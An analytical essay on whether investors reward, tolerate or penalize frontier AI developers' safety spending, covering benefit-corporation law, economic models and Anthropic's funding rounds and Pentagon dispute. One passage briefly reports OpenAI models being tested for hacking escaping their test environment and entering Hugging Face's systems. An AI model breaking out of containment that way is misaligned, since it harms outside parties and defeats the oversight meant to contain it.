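# How investors treat frontier AI developers' spending on safety

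## What safety spending is and how investors can act on it

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. To prevent harm from those models, they spend money, computing power and staff time, and sometimes give up sales. All of this counts as safety spending, and investors bear the cost. At a private company the money comes from investors who bought shares in funding rounds, while at Google and Meta it comes out of profits that would otherwise belong to shareholders.

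Investors can reward safety spending by paying more for a company because of it, tolerate it by paying the same despite it, or penalize it by paying less or pressing for cuts. Their response matters most for work that no customer will pay for. A bank will pay for a chatbot that does not insult its clients, but nobody yet buys research on controlling future models. A developer can continue that research only as long as its owners allow it or cannot stop it.

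### Four kinds of safety spending

Some safety spending pays for ordinary product work. Training a model to follow instructions, or to refuse to give legal advice it is not qualified to give, makes the model safer and easier to sell. The developer sees a return with the next release or contract, so even an investor with no interest in AI risk would approve the budget.

Protection against misuse and liability works more like insurance. Filters, security and monitoring pay off by preventing lawsuits, fines and lost customers, but nobody can predict when. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and entered the systems of the code-hosting firm Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI put a new monitoring system on its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20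 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. Shareholders therefore pay now to guard against a breach that might not have happened anyway.

Long-term alignment research aims to keep future, more capable systems acting as intended. Any return is years away, and a developer that publishes its findings shares them with its competitors. The research can help a company sooner by attracting researchers who care about it, but this recruiting benefit would disappear if they stopped caring.

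Forgone sales may be the largest cost of safety, though they never appear in a budget. A developer that delays a model or restricts who may use it loses revenue at once, and rivals can pick up the customers. In the same month OpenAI stopped one stage of training, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the trade-off formally. A lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers, so extra safety work must take computing power from one of the other two. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer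 for better models. A regulator sets the lab's limits in Gan's model, so the results describe what a lab gives up for safety, not how much shareholders would agree to give up.

An investor who says that safety is good for business may mean only work that improves the product. That investor could consistently support making chatbots more reliable, be indifferent to alignment research and object to delaying a release.

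### Who finances the developers, and what they can do

Venture funds buy shares in young private companies and need to sell them at a much higher price some years later. Strategic investors, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, invest partly because they sell to, buy from or partner with the developer. If they rent computing power to the developer, a paused training run can reduce their sales as well as the value of their stake. Sovereign funds invest a state's savings and can wait longer. Employees hold shares as part of their pay. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, anyone can own it, including pension and index funds. Anthropic has raised private money from the venture firm Lightspeed, the investment firm Coatue, Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and Amazon, among others, according to the blog essay *Two Anthropics*.

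The crudest way for an investor who dislikes a safety budget to act is to offer less for new shares or decline to buy any. That threat works on a company that needs cash, but Anthropic has had little need of it lately. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's accounts as showing $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand.

Private investors can also write conditions into the contract, such as a right to see internal figures or veto certain decisions. These agreements are usually confidential, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence, because a clause about safety would show an investor's attitude better than an interview would. Some investors get a board seat, which gives them a say over budgets and who runs the company.

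Investors in some developers have less voting power than the size of their investment would suggest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board. Public shareholders who lose a vote, or have no effective vote, can still sell. Enough selling lowers the share price, which makes raising capital more expensive and reduces the value of employees' pay. Holders of private shares often have to find a buyer first, and an index fund generally has to keep whatever is in its index.

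### Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company ultimately work for the financial benefit of its stockholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company with broader duties. The Delaware Code's subchapter on *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

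The Code sets no minimum for that benefit. Directors satisfy their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A large alignment budget would pass that test, and a small one very probably would too.

Only stockholders can enforce the balance. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit, so someone harmed by an unsafe model cannot sue the board for giving safety too little weight. Stockholders can sue if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Two percent of a company worth $1.2 trillion is $24 billion, so listing lets far more stockholders sue, including any who think the board spends too much on safety. The company must also give stockholders a statement at least every two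 years on how it has promoted its public benefit, judged by standards the board chooses. The Code does not require the company to publish the statement or say how much it spends on safety.

The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026. As Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco recount in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), a private PBC had raised money from two existing investors through debt convertible into shares. Conversion would raise the investors' stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Current and former stockholders sued, arguing among other things that the board's committee had not properly looked for a better deal. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders when they sell control, but the judge held that directors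 of a PBC must instead strike the three-way balance, and dismissed the claims.

Simmerman and colleagues, whose law firm is also listed as counsel on Anthropic's registration statement, conclude that PBC boards should have significant protection and flexibility. That seems right. The flexibility would protect directors who give up profit for safety, but in this case it protected directors who handed control to financiers. The legal form by itself also doesn't seem to deter stock market investors. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to do so soon.

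### Three hypotheses, and why a valuation cannot choose between them

If investors reward safety spending, we would expect them to pay more for a developer that spends more on safety than for one that spends less but has the same sales, staff and prospects. We would also expect them to ask for safety commitments before they sign, and a costly precaution to raise the share price or at least limit its fall. If investors penalize safety spending, we would expect the cautious developer to be valued lower, directors who represent investors to push for earlier releases, and shareholders to sell when a company holds back a model. If investors tolerate safety spending, we would expect it to have very little effect on prices, and investors to sign without conditions for or against safety and respond to the company's sales figures.

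Investors may tolerate safety spending for at least two reasons. Some may accept the expense on principle. Others may accept it only because it is too small to argue about, and would stop accepting it if it grew.

A developer's rising valuation is weak evidence that investors reward its safety spending. Anthropic again received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and investors have paid a great deal for its shares. But Anthropic was also growing fast. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, and calls that a disappointing quarter. Its reputation for safety also attracted talented researchers, who help build better products. Fortune (2024) described the company as the main beneficiary of AI researchers' unease about safety elsewhere, at a time when the alignment researcher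 Jan Leike had just left OpenAI for Anthropic. Investors pay the same price per share whether they are buying because of the safety work, the researchers or the revenue, so the price doesn't show which of these they value. Growth can also lead to more safety spending, since a company with fast-growing sales can afford more safety staff.

The effect of a safety program on a company's value is also too small to pick out from other price swings. A $2 billion program is 0.17 percent of the value of a $1.2 trillion company. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by about 4 percent, about 24 times as much, when its third-quarter revenue became known.

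There are only a handful of frontier developers and hardly any data, so it is hard to compare developers of similar growth and see whether safety spending still makes a difference. The research group Epoch AI sorts the spending of three AI companies into computing power for research and development, other computing power, staff and the rest, with no category for safety. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with roughly a tenth of that going to the final training runs of released models, but it notes that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their computing power.

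The most informative figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate leaves out the computing power that serves customers, and one week may not be typical. Anthropic also cautions, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家, that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the whole effort. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that outside evaluators will monitor such figures, which would make them considerably more useful to investors.

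Staff numbers also suggest that safety's share is small. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to the money spent on making models more powerful. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives the count as roughly 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. OpenAI accounts for about 200 of them and xAI for two or three. Mentat criticizes the count for lacking a clear definition of safety work, so the percentage is a rough guide at best.

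If these shares are even roughly correct, investors' silence about safety budgets is weak evidence that they approve. They may consider six percent of research computing too small to dispute. A better test is how investors respond when a safety decision costs a developer substantial money and they are free to act.

### When safety pays for shareholders

Suppose a company worth $1.2 trillion faces a possible accident that would make its shares worthless, and it can spend $2 billion to lower the chance of that accident by 0.1 percentage points. The spending saves shareholders an expected 0.001 × $1.2 trillion = $1.2 billion, which leaves them an expected $800 million worse off. If the accident would cost society $20 trillion, the spending saves society an expected 0.001 × $20 trillion = $20 billion, ten times what it costs. Shareholders who look only at this company therefore have a financial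 reason to vote against spending that everyone else should want them to approve.

The shareholders' answer could easily change. They break even if the $2 billion lowers the risk by 0.17 points instead of 0.1, and estimates of what safety work achieves differ by far more than that. In one of Gan's simulations, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent. An 11-point reduction would be worth $132 billion to the shareholders in the example. That figure depends heavily on the assumed effect of safety research, which nobody has measured, but it shows that a purely selfish owner could favor a very large safety budget.

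The spending also pays for itself if investors believe the company will soon be worth $2 trillion, because they then have more to lose. Optimism about AI profits is therefore a reason to protect them. The spending would also pay for itself if the safety work brought in $800 million by other routes, such as contracts with cautious customers or lower recruitment costs, or if one payment bought the same reduction in risk for two years running. Shareholders may also count losses on their other investments, and they break even if the accident would destroy $800 billion of those. So universal owners, the large funds that hold a slice of the whole market, might judge the spending differently from a founder.

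Other assumptions weaken the case for spending. If an accident would destroy only half of the company's value, preventing it benefits the owners half as much. If a rival's accident would bring down the whole industry, a careful company removes only its own part of the danger. Legal liability is a weaker incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares. If a court awarded $20 trillion in damages against a $1.2 trillion company, most of the award would go unpaid. Liability would work much better for an accident that cost outsiders $50 billion, because the company could pay and its owners would bear the loss.

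Economists call this kind of gap a market failure. The people who decide how much to spend on safety bear only part of the harm, so they buy too little prevention. Competition can widen the gap because customers may move to a faster rival. Publishing safety findings can also widen it because rivals can use them without paying for them. Regulation could force companies to close the gap, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, finds that most initiatives for managing AI risk remain voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models. Where such promises have no legal force, whether a company keeps an expensive one depends largely on its owners and whoever controls its board. The review also mentions that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust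 and hold back adoption, which would reduce developers' sales and so gives them a private reason to spend on safety.

### Tsoy's model of the supply chain

The accident example includes only the developer, but most developers also sell their models to other businesses, which build products on them and take the blame when something goes wrong. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a mathematical model of this supply chain and finds that safety spending can differ from the most profitable level even when every company cares only about profit.

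The players are one provider of a language model and at least two competing firms that use it, for instance travel agencies with a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. Each firm then bargains with the provider over an access fee, decides how much extra safety training to do, and chooses how much to sell. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving a traveler bad legal advice, cost the firms money. In the basic version, accidents cost the provider nothing directly, so it invests in safety only because a safer model can command a higher fee.

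Tsoy measures safety investment in training data. A firm's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's data, k is the firm's own data, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The number b is the penalty for too little training, and β describes how quickly more data reduces it. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general-purpose data suit a particular firm's task less well than the firm's own. Each firm tops up the provider's effort to a target level and stops there. More safety work by the provider therefore replaces the firms' own work at first, and raises the total only when the provider goes beyond the target alone.

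The provider may invest too little because it pays the full cost but has to bargain over the benefit. Suppose it captures half of the gain from each deal, the firms pay by subscription, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms still do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize industry-wide profits. The firms would gain collectively by paying it to collect more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

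The competing firms err in the other direction, spending more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Much of its gain is their loss, so the gain largely cancels out across the industry. With five firms and a substitutability of 0.5 (on a scale where 0 means unrelated products and 1 means identical ones), each firm's profit is about 2.3 times as sensitive to its own costs as the industry's total profit is. The main analysis does not count harm to consumers, so it does not show whether the firms spend enough to protect the public.

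In one extension of Tsoy's model, a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, and the provider charges more but safety investment stays the same. In another, competition between several providers lowers fees without changing investment, provided that customers cannot switch freely. This second result seems to conflict with the common worry that a race between developers erodes safety, but it applies only to a restricted kind of safety. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, and in it extra safety work never makes the product less useful or delays its release. It therefore leaves out long-term alignment research and forgone sales, the two kinds of spending most likely to cause disagreement between a developer and its owners.

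Investors are absent too. The provider maximizes profit and has no funding rounds, share price, or board whose members disagree about how long to wait for a return. Tsoy's provider is best read as representing what an owner interested only in profit would want. Such an owner would finance safety training up to the point where access fees stop repaying it, and would need another reason to spend more.

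## Anthropic's private fundraising, 2021 to May 2026

Anthropic's first investors had such a reason. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers had just founded the company when it raised $124 million in May 2021 in a Series A, a start-up's first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety research; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic (2021) announced that the money would pay for research into making large AI systems more reliable and easier to interpret, and that the company would concentrate on research for now.

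These investors can hardly have had a sales forecast. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Amodei recalls in Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (2025). That makes the Series A the clearest case in Anthropic's history of investors paying for long-term alignment research. Some of them may also have bet that people who had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, would eventually find a product.

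### Did it matter who invested first?

Tallinn said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that he aimed to "displace money that doesn't care". An owner who shares the founders' worries is unlikely to press them to cut the safety budget. Tallinn also wanted a say in governance. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead of taking one himself, because he wanted a director who would represent his concerns. An investor who rewards safety spending would make this kind of request, but the later lead investors' announcements contain nothing like it.

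By 2023 Tallinn thought the plan had failed. He still called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and said it had held back its chatbot Claude to deal with safety concerns. But Anthropic had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development (it said it does not sign petitions). Tallinn had also worried from the start that another competitor would speed up the race.

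He has since written that the founders would have raised a similar amount without investors like him, possibly at a higher valuation. As he understands it, they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to drive their early strategy. If he is right, the mission-motivated investors paid no premium for safety, and the founders may have accepted a lower valuation to get patient owners. *Two Anthropics* argues instead that investors paid a safety premium between 2021 and 2023, which should now shrink. The essay does not measure that premium, and I would give more weight to the investor's account because he led the round.

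Tallinn is also unsure whether his investment did any net good, though it is not obvious to him that declining would have been better. He invests in AI and spends the proceeds on AI safety, a policy he describes as similar to Moskovitz's. The policy works as a hedge because the shares gain value if AI advances quickly, which is when safety charities most need money. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought would increase the danger. The hedge does not address that objection, since an investor's name can help a company even if other investors could have supplied the money. Tallinn concedes that pointing to safety-minded backers may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

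Others give the early money more credit, arguing that it let Anthropic settle its culture and governance before it had customers. The timing is consistent with this. When Anthropic raised its Series B in 2022, it had about 40 employees and no product, and its president, Daniela Amodei, said the company was now working on the culture and governance it would need as it grew. Investors later cited Anthropic's cultural strengths as a reason for holding its shares, as the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford does in *Cultivating uncertainty* (2026). But the founders left OpenAI with firm views about safety, so they might well have built the same culture with a venture fund's money.

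Anthropic was not bound by everything its early backers wanted. Moskovitz reportedly believed that the company had a policy of not pushing forward the frontier of AI capability, but some employees later said that this had been a priority in the early years and that the company had never promised it. Tallinn's influence has also faded. In an April 2026 interview with the physicist and podcaster Stephen Hsu, he said that each individual stakeholder has had less and less voice as Anthropic has grown. He had no direct part in the company's decision that spring to hold back its Mythos model.

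### How conventional investors took over

Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million Series B. He was then a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the gravest risks to humanity, so this was still partly mission-motivated money. FTX invested $500 million for non-voting shares and collapsed later that year. According to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), FTX's bankruptcy estate held roughly 8 percent of Anthropic and in 2024 sold shares to institutional buyers for a reported $884 million. The estate had creditors to repay, so the sale is not evidence of its view of safety, but it moved a large block of shares to ordinary financial investors.

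Venture capital firms were investing by then. Spark Capital led the Series C in 2023, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board. Anthropic thanked its investors for supporting its experiments with corporate governance, so these investors knew before investing that the company's structure would be unconventional. Menlo Ventures led the Series D, and Lightspeed invested in that round in early 2024.

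Google invested $300 million in Anthropic around the start of 2023 and another $1 billion two years later. Amazon doubled its investment to $8 billion in late 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research*, 2025), and Amazon Web Services became Anthropic's main cloud provider. In April 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Anthropic in turn agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

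The figures below come from Anthropic's announcements of its Series E, F, G and H rounds and the three earlier rounds. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Led by | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, May 2021 | $124 million | Not announced | Jaan Tallinn | None |
| B, 2022 | $580 million | Not announced | Sam Bankman-Fried | None |
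| C, May 2023 | $450 million | Not announced | Spark Capital | Not announced |
| E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | About $1 billion (start of year) |
| F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, with Fidelity and Lightspeed | Over $5 billion |
| G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue | $14 billion |
| H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | Over $47 billion |

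The data company PitchBook (2026) puts Anthropic's private fundraising over this period at $126.8 billion. The Series A and B supplied $704 million, about 0.6 percent of the total, and not all of the money in those two rounds came from people worried about AI. Other investors funded nearly all of Anthropic's growth, whatever effect the early backers had on its culture.

### What the lead investors said they were buying

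Eight of the firms that led rounds between March 2025 and May 2026 publicly explained their investments, some in their own essays and others only in a few sentences for Anthropic's announcement.

| Reason | Lead investors who gave it |
|---|---|
| Business adoption or commercial prospects | All eight |
| The team | Coatue, GIC, Greenoaks, ICONIQ, Lightspeed |
| Reliability for business customers | Coatue, ICONIQ, Lightspeed |
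| Coding products | Coatue, ICONIQ |
| Safety, by name | GIC, ICONIQ, Lightspeed |
| Long-term alignment research | None |

The three firms that named safety all tied it to sales. In *Lightspeed Announces Lead Investment in Anthropic's $3.5B Series E Financing*, Mhatre, Chahal and Duesterhoeft (2025) wrote that Anthropic's commitment to safety and interpretability set it apart, because businesses will not build AI into their work unless it is reliable, interpretable and secure. Their main bet was on capability, since they expected most of the value in AI to go to whoever has the most advanced models. GIC (2026) said Anthropic was setting a new standard for "safety, performance, and scale", which it expected to drive the company's long-term success.

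ICONIQ, an investment firm that led the Series F, came closest to valuing safety for its own sake. Its essay *Partnering with Anthropic* praised Amodei's clear view of the risks of AI and the founders' wish to develop it for the benefit of humanity. Divesh Makan, a partner at ICONIQ, said the investment reflected a belief in the founders' values. But the essay also attributed Anthropic's 300,000 business customers to the company's focus on safety and reliability and its understanding of software developers. Five months later, ICONIQ's *Deepening our Partnership with Anthropic* still praised the company for "leading responsibility", and gave more space to the coding tool Claude Code and its $2.5 billion of run-rate revenue.

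Laffont, Swisher and colleagues at Coatue didn't mention safety in *Our Partnership with Anthropic*. They wrote that focusing on code had helped Anthropic build its next models faster and had opened the way to other office work, and that Anthropic had grown about 14-fold in a year at a size where the big cloud businesses had grown 1.6-fold. None of the four lead investors in the Series H named safety, though Neil Mehta of Greenoaks said the company's mission reinforced its commercial momentum.

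Investors that did not lead these rounds said much the same. In *Anthropic's $13B Series F* (2025), Salesforce Ventures recalled Anthropic's early thesis that AI would reach mass adoption only if it was safe and interpretable. Menlo listed safety after performance and functionality.

All of these firms own shares in the company they are praising, and praising its safety work commits them to nothing, so I would read little into the fact that three of them mentioned safety. The omissions are somewhat more informative, at least in Coatue's case, because Coatue wrote a whole essay. A Series H investor with only three sentences may have left safety out for lack of space.

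Anthropic mentioned safety research more often than its investors did. It listed alignment or safety research among the uses of the Series E, F and H money. In the Series G announcement, the word "safety" appears only in a quotation from GIC, and Anthropic said the money would go to frontier research, products and infrastructure.

Customer demand gives some support to the commercial argument for safety. Kahn reports that Salesforce's clients in finance and health care pushed it toward Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. But Kahn also found that Claude was winning business customers largely because it was better at their work, above all coding. These customers want safety in the sense of ordinary product quality, not long-term alignment research.

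Coatue's private sales pitch is better evidence than any announcement, because Coatue did not write it for Anthropic's customers or staff. Newcomer (2026), in *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*, published figures from slides that the firm had shown to prospective investors in January. Coatue expected Anthropic to lose $14 billion in 2026, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, and to earn $48 billion on the same measure in 2031, on revenue of $200 billion. It then valued the company in 2030 at about 41 times the following year's earnings:

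41 × $48 billion ≈ $2 trillion

In a calculation like this, safety spending matters only through its effect on earnings. If Anthropic spent an extra $1 billion a year on alignment research that brought in no revenue, Coatue's method would lower the projected value by about $41 billion, or 2 percent. That reduction is small compared with the uncertainty about revenue. Coatue expected run-rate revenue of $30 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic passed $47 billion in May.

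### Whether the terms changed

FTX already held non-voting shares in Anthropic in 2022, before the company raised conventional capital. Strategic partners later became the main holders of such shares. Non-voting shares protect a safety budget from the investors who hold them. Anthropic could insist on them because it had more offers than it needed and could replace an investor who objected to the alignment team. It reportedly sought $2 billion in its Series E and raised $3.5 billion.

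Smalera, citing CNBC, reports that Amazon's promise of up to $20 billion depends on commercial milestones. Amazon gains nothing from an unsafe model, but a delayed release could postpone both Anthropic's sales and Amazon's next payment. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to hurry, even if nobody asks it to.

Anthropic's need for capital also changed whose money it would take. In July 2025 Amodei told staff, in a memo that Wired obtained, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, but argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without Gulf money. Qatar's sovereign fund joined the Series F two months later. MGX, which The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion* identifies as an Abu Dhabi technology fund, co-led the Series G. Amodei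 compromised on who should profit from Anthropic, which is different from cutting safety work, but he did so to keep pace with competitors and before any investor had asked him to.

Similar reasoning could explain the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules tying safeguards to how capable its models are. *Two Anthropics* cites a Time report that in early 2026 the company replaced its flagship safety pledge with a non-binding framework that it said "can and will change". A binding promise of this kind matters most when it is expensive to keep, so dropping it was a real retreat.

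I know of no evidence that investors asked for the change. *Two Anthropics* attributes it to competition with less constrained developers and doesn't discuss investors' role. That February, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). Commercial pressure can come from customers and competitors as well as shareholders, so his remark doesn't establish whether investors asked for the change.

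Competition and investor pressure are hard to separate. Tallinn told Hsu that, until Mythos, a company with a capable model had to release it as fast as possible to build revenue and attract investment. If developers race partly to impress the people who will finance the next model, investors can weaken a safety policy even if they have never read it. I find this plausible, but it is an argument about incentives, and no document or witness ties it to this decision.

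### Safety or growth?

Between the Series E in March 2025 and the Series H in May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about 16-fold while its run-rate revenue rose about 47-fold. Investors paid roughly 61 times run-rate revenue in March 2025, 37 times in September, 27 times in February 2026 and 21 times in May. If they had been paying mainly for safety, we would expect the valuation to have risen faster than revenue as Anthropic's reputation for safety spread. The multiple normally falls as a company grows, and a small, constant safety premium could be hidden inside it, but growth is enough to explain the rise in valuation without one.

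The months between February and May 2026 offer a slightly better test, because early that year Anthropic broke a pledge by weakening its scaling policy and lost government business in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use. The multiple fell by about a quarter from the Series G to the Series H, but it had fallen by about the same proportion from the Series F to the Series G, so neither event had a visible effect. In January, Coatue projected that Anthropic's revenue would reach $200 billion in 2031. PitchBook calculates that the May price made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That jump in expected sales could hide almost any reaction to either event.

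I think the investors of 2025 and 2026 paid for growth and tolerated the safety spending that came with it. They probably rewarded some of that spending indirectly. Tallinn points out that AI researchers are reluctant to work for a leader who dismisses the dangers of AI, and he sees the enormous sums Meta has paid for talent as some evidence that such leaders have to pay more. If alignment research helped Anthropic hire the people who built Claude Code, then Coatue indirectly rewarded that research, though it didn't mention it.

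## How investors responded when Anthropic gave up sales

Anthropic twice turned away revenue on safety grounds in early 2026. In February it refused to let the US military use its models without restrictions, and in April it kept its most capable model off general sale. Both decisions came between its February and May funding rounds, so investors who disliked them could have offered less in May or not invested.

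### The Pentagon dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) dates the dispute to that fall, when the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

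These restrictions cost Anthropic almost nothing except the sales it gave up. They were clauses in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the military used Claude.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on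 the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported every lawful national security use apart from its two exceptions. OpenAI announced its own classified deal with the Pentagon the same day.

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it. Her ruling struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

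The federal appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*), and the judges upheld it two to one on September 25. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused these uses, because an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. After the ruling, any developer that sells to the military could lose more by imposing similar restrictions.

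Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on November 20. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

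### The revenue at stake

The contract was worth only about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mathews (2026), who cites Bloomberg in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. The larger danger was that other customers would leave to protect their own government business. In March, Anthropic's executives gave the court a range of estimates, reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

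| Sales at risk | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| All work for the Pentagon, including through contractors | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 |
| All public-sector customers | More than $500 million a year |
| Defense contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | 50 to 100 percent of their spending |
| The whole business, weighted by how customers might react | "Multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 |

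One partner had already switched to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, ending Anthropic's hopes of more than $100 million in revenue. Talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million had stalled, and a financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract. More than 100 business customers had asked what the designation meant for them.

Anthropic was asking for emergency relief, so it had good reason to make the damage look large, but in April the appeals court described the financial risk as "relatively contained". By September Anthropic was claiming that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May, so if that claim is right, revenue would have grown even faster without the designation.

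Anthropic repeated the warning to prospective shareholders in the prospectus it published in October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company said the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It added that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protection. Anyone who bought shares at the listing therefore had written notice that a safety position can provoke political retaliation, which can cost more than the original contract.

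### Backers, critics and silent shareholders

Mathews spoke to six people who had invested in Anthropic and found them divided. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the refusal to be a "net positive" and said Amodei had done the right thing either way. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital published an essay supporting Amodei and called him a kind of champion of ethics. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its views on surveillance and autonomous weapons but was disappointed to see the argument in public. He also warned that America's adversaries accept far fewer constraints.

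Hable came closest to rewarding safety for its own sake, since he approved of the refusal even at a loss. But Anthropic has about 270 smaller investors, and its largest investors have much more influence than any of these four.

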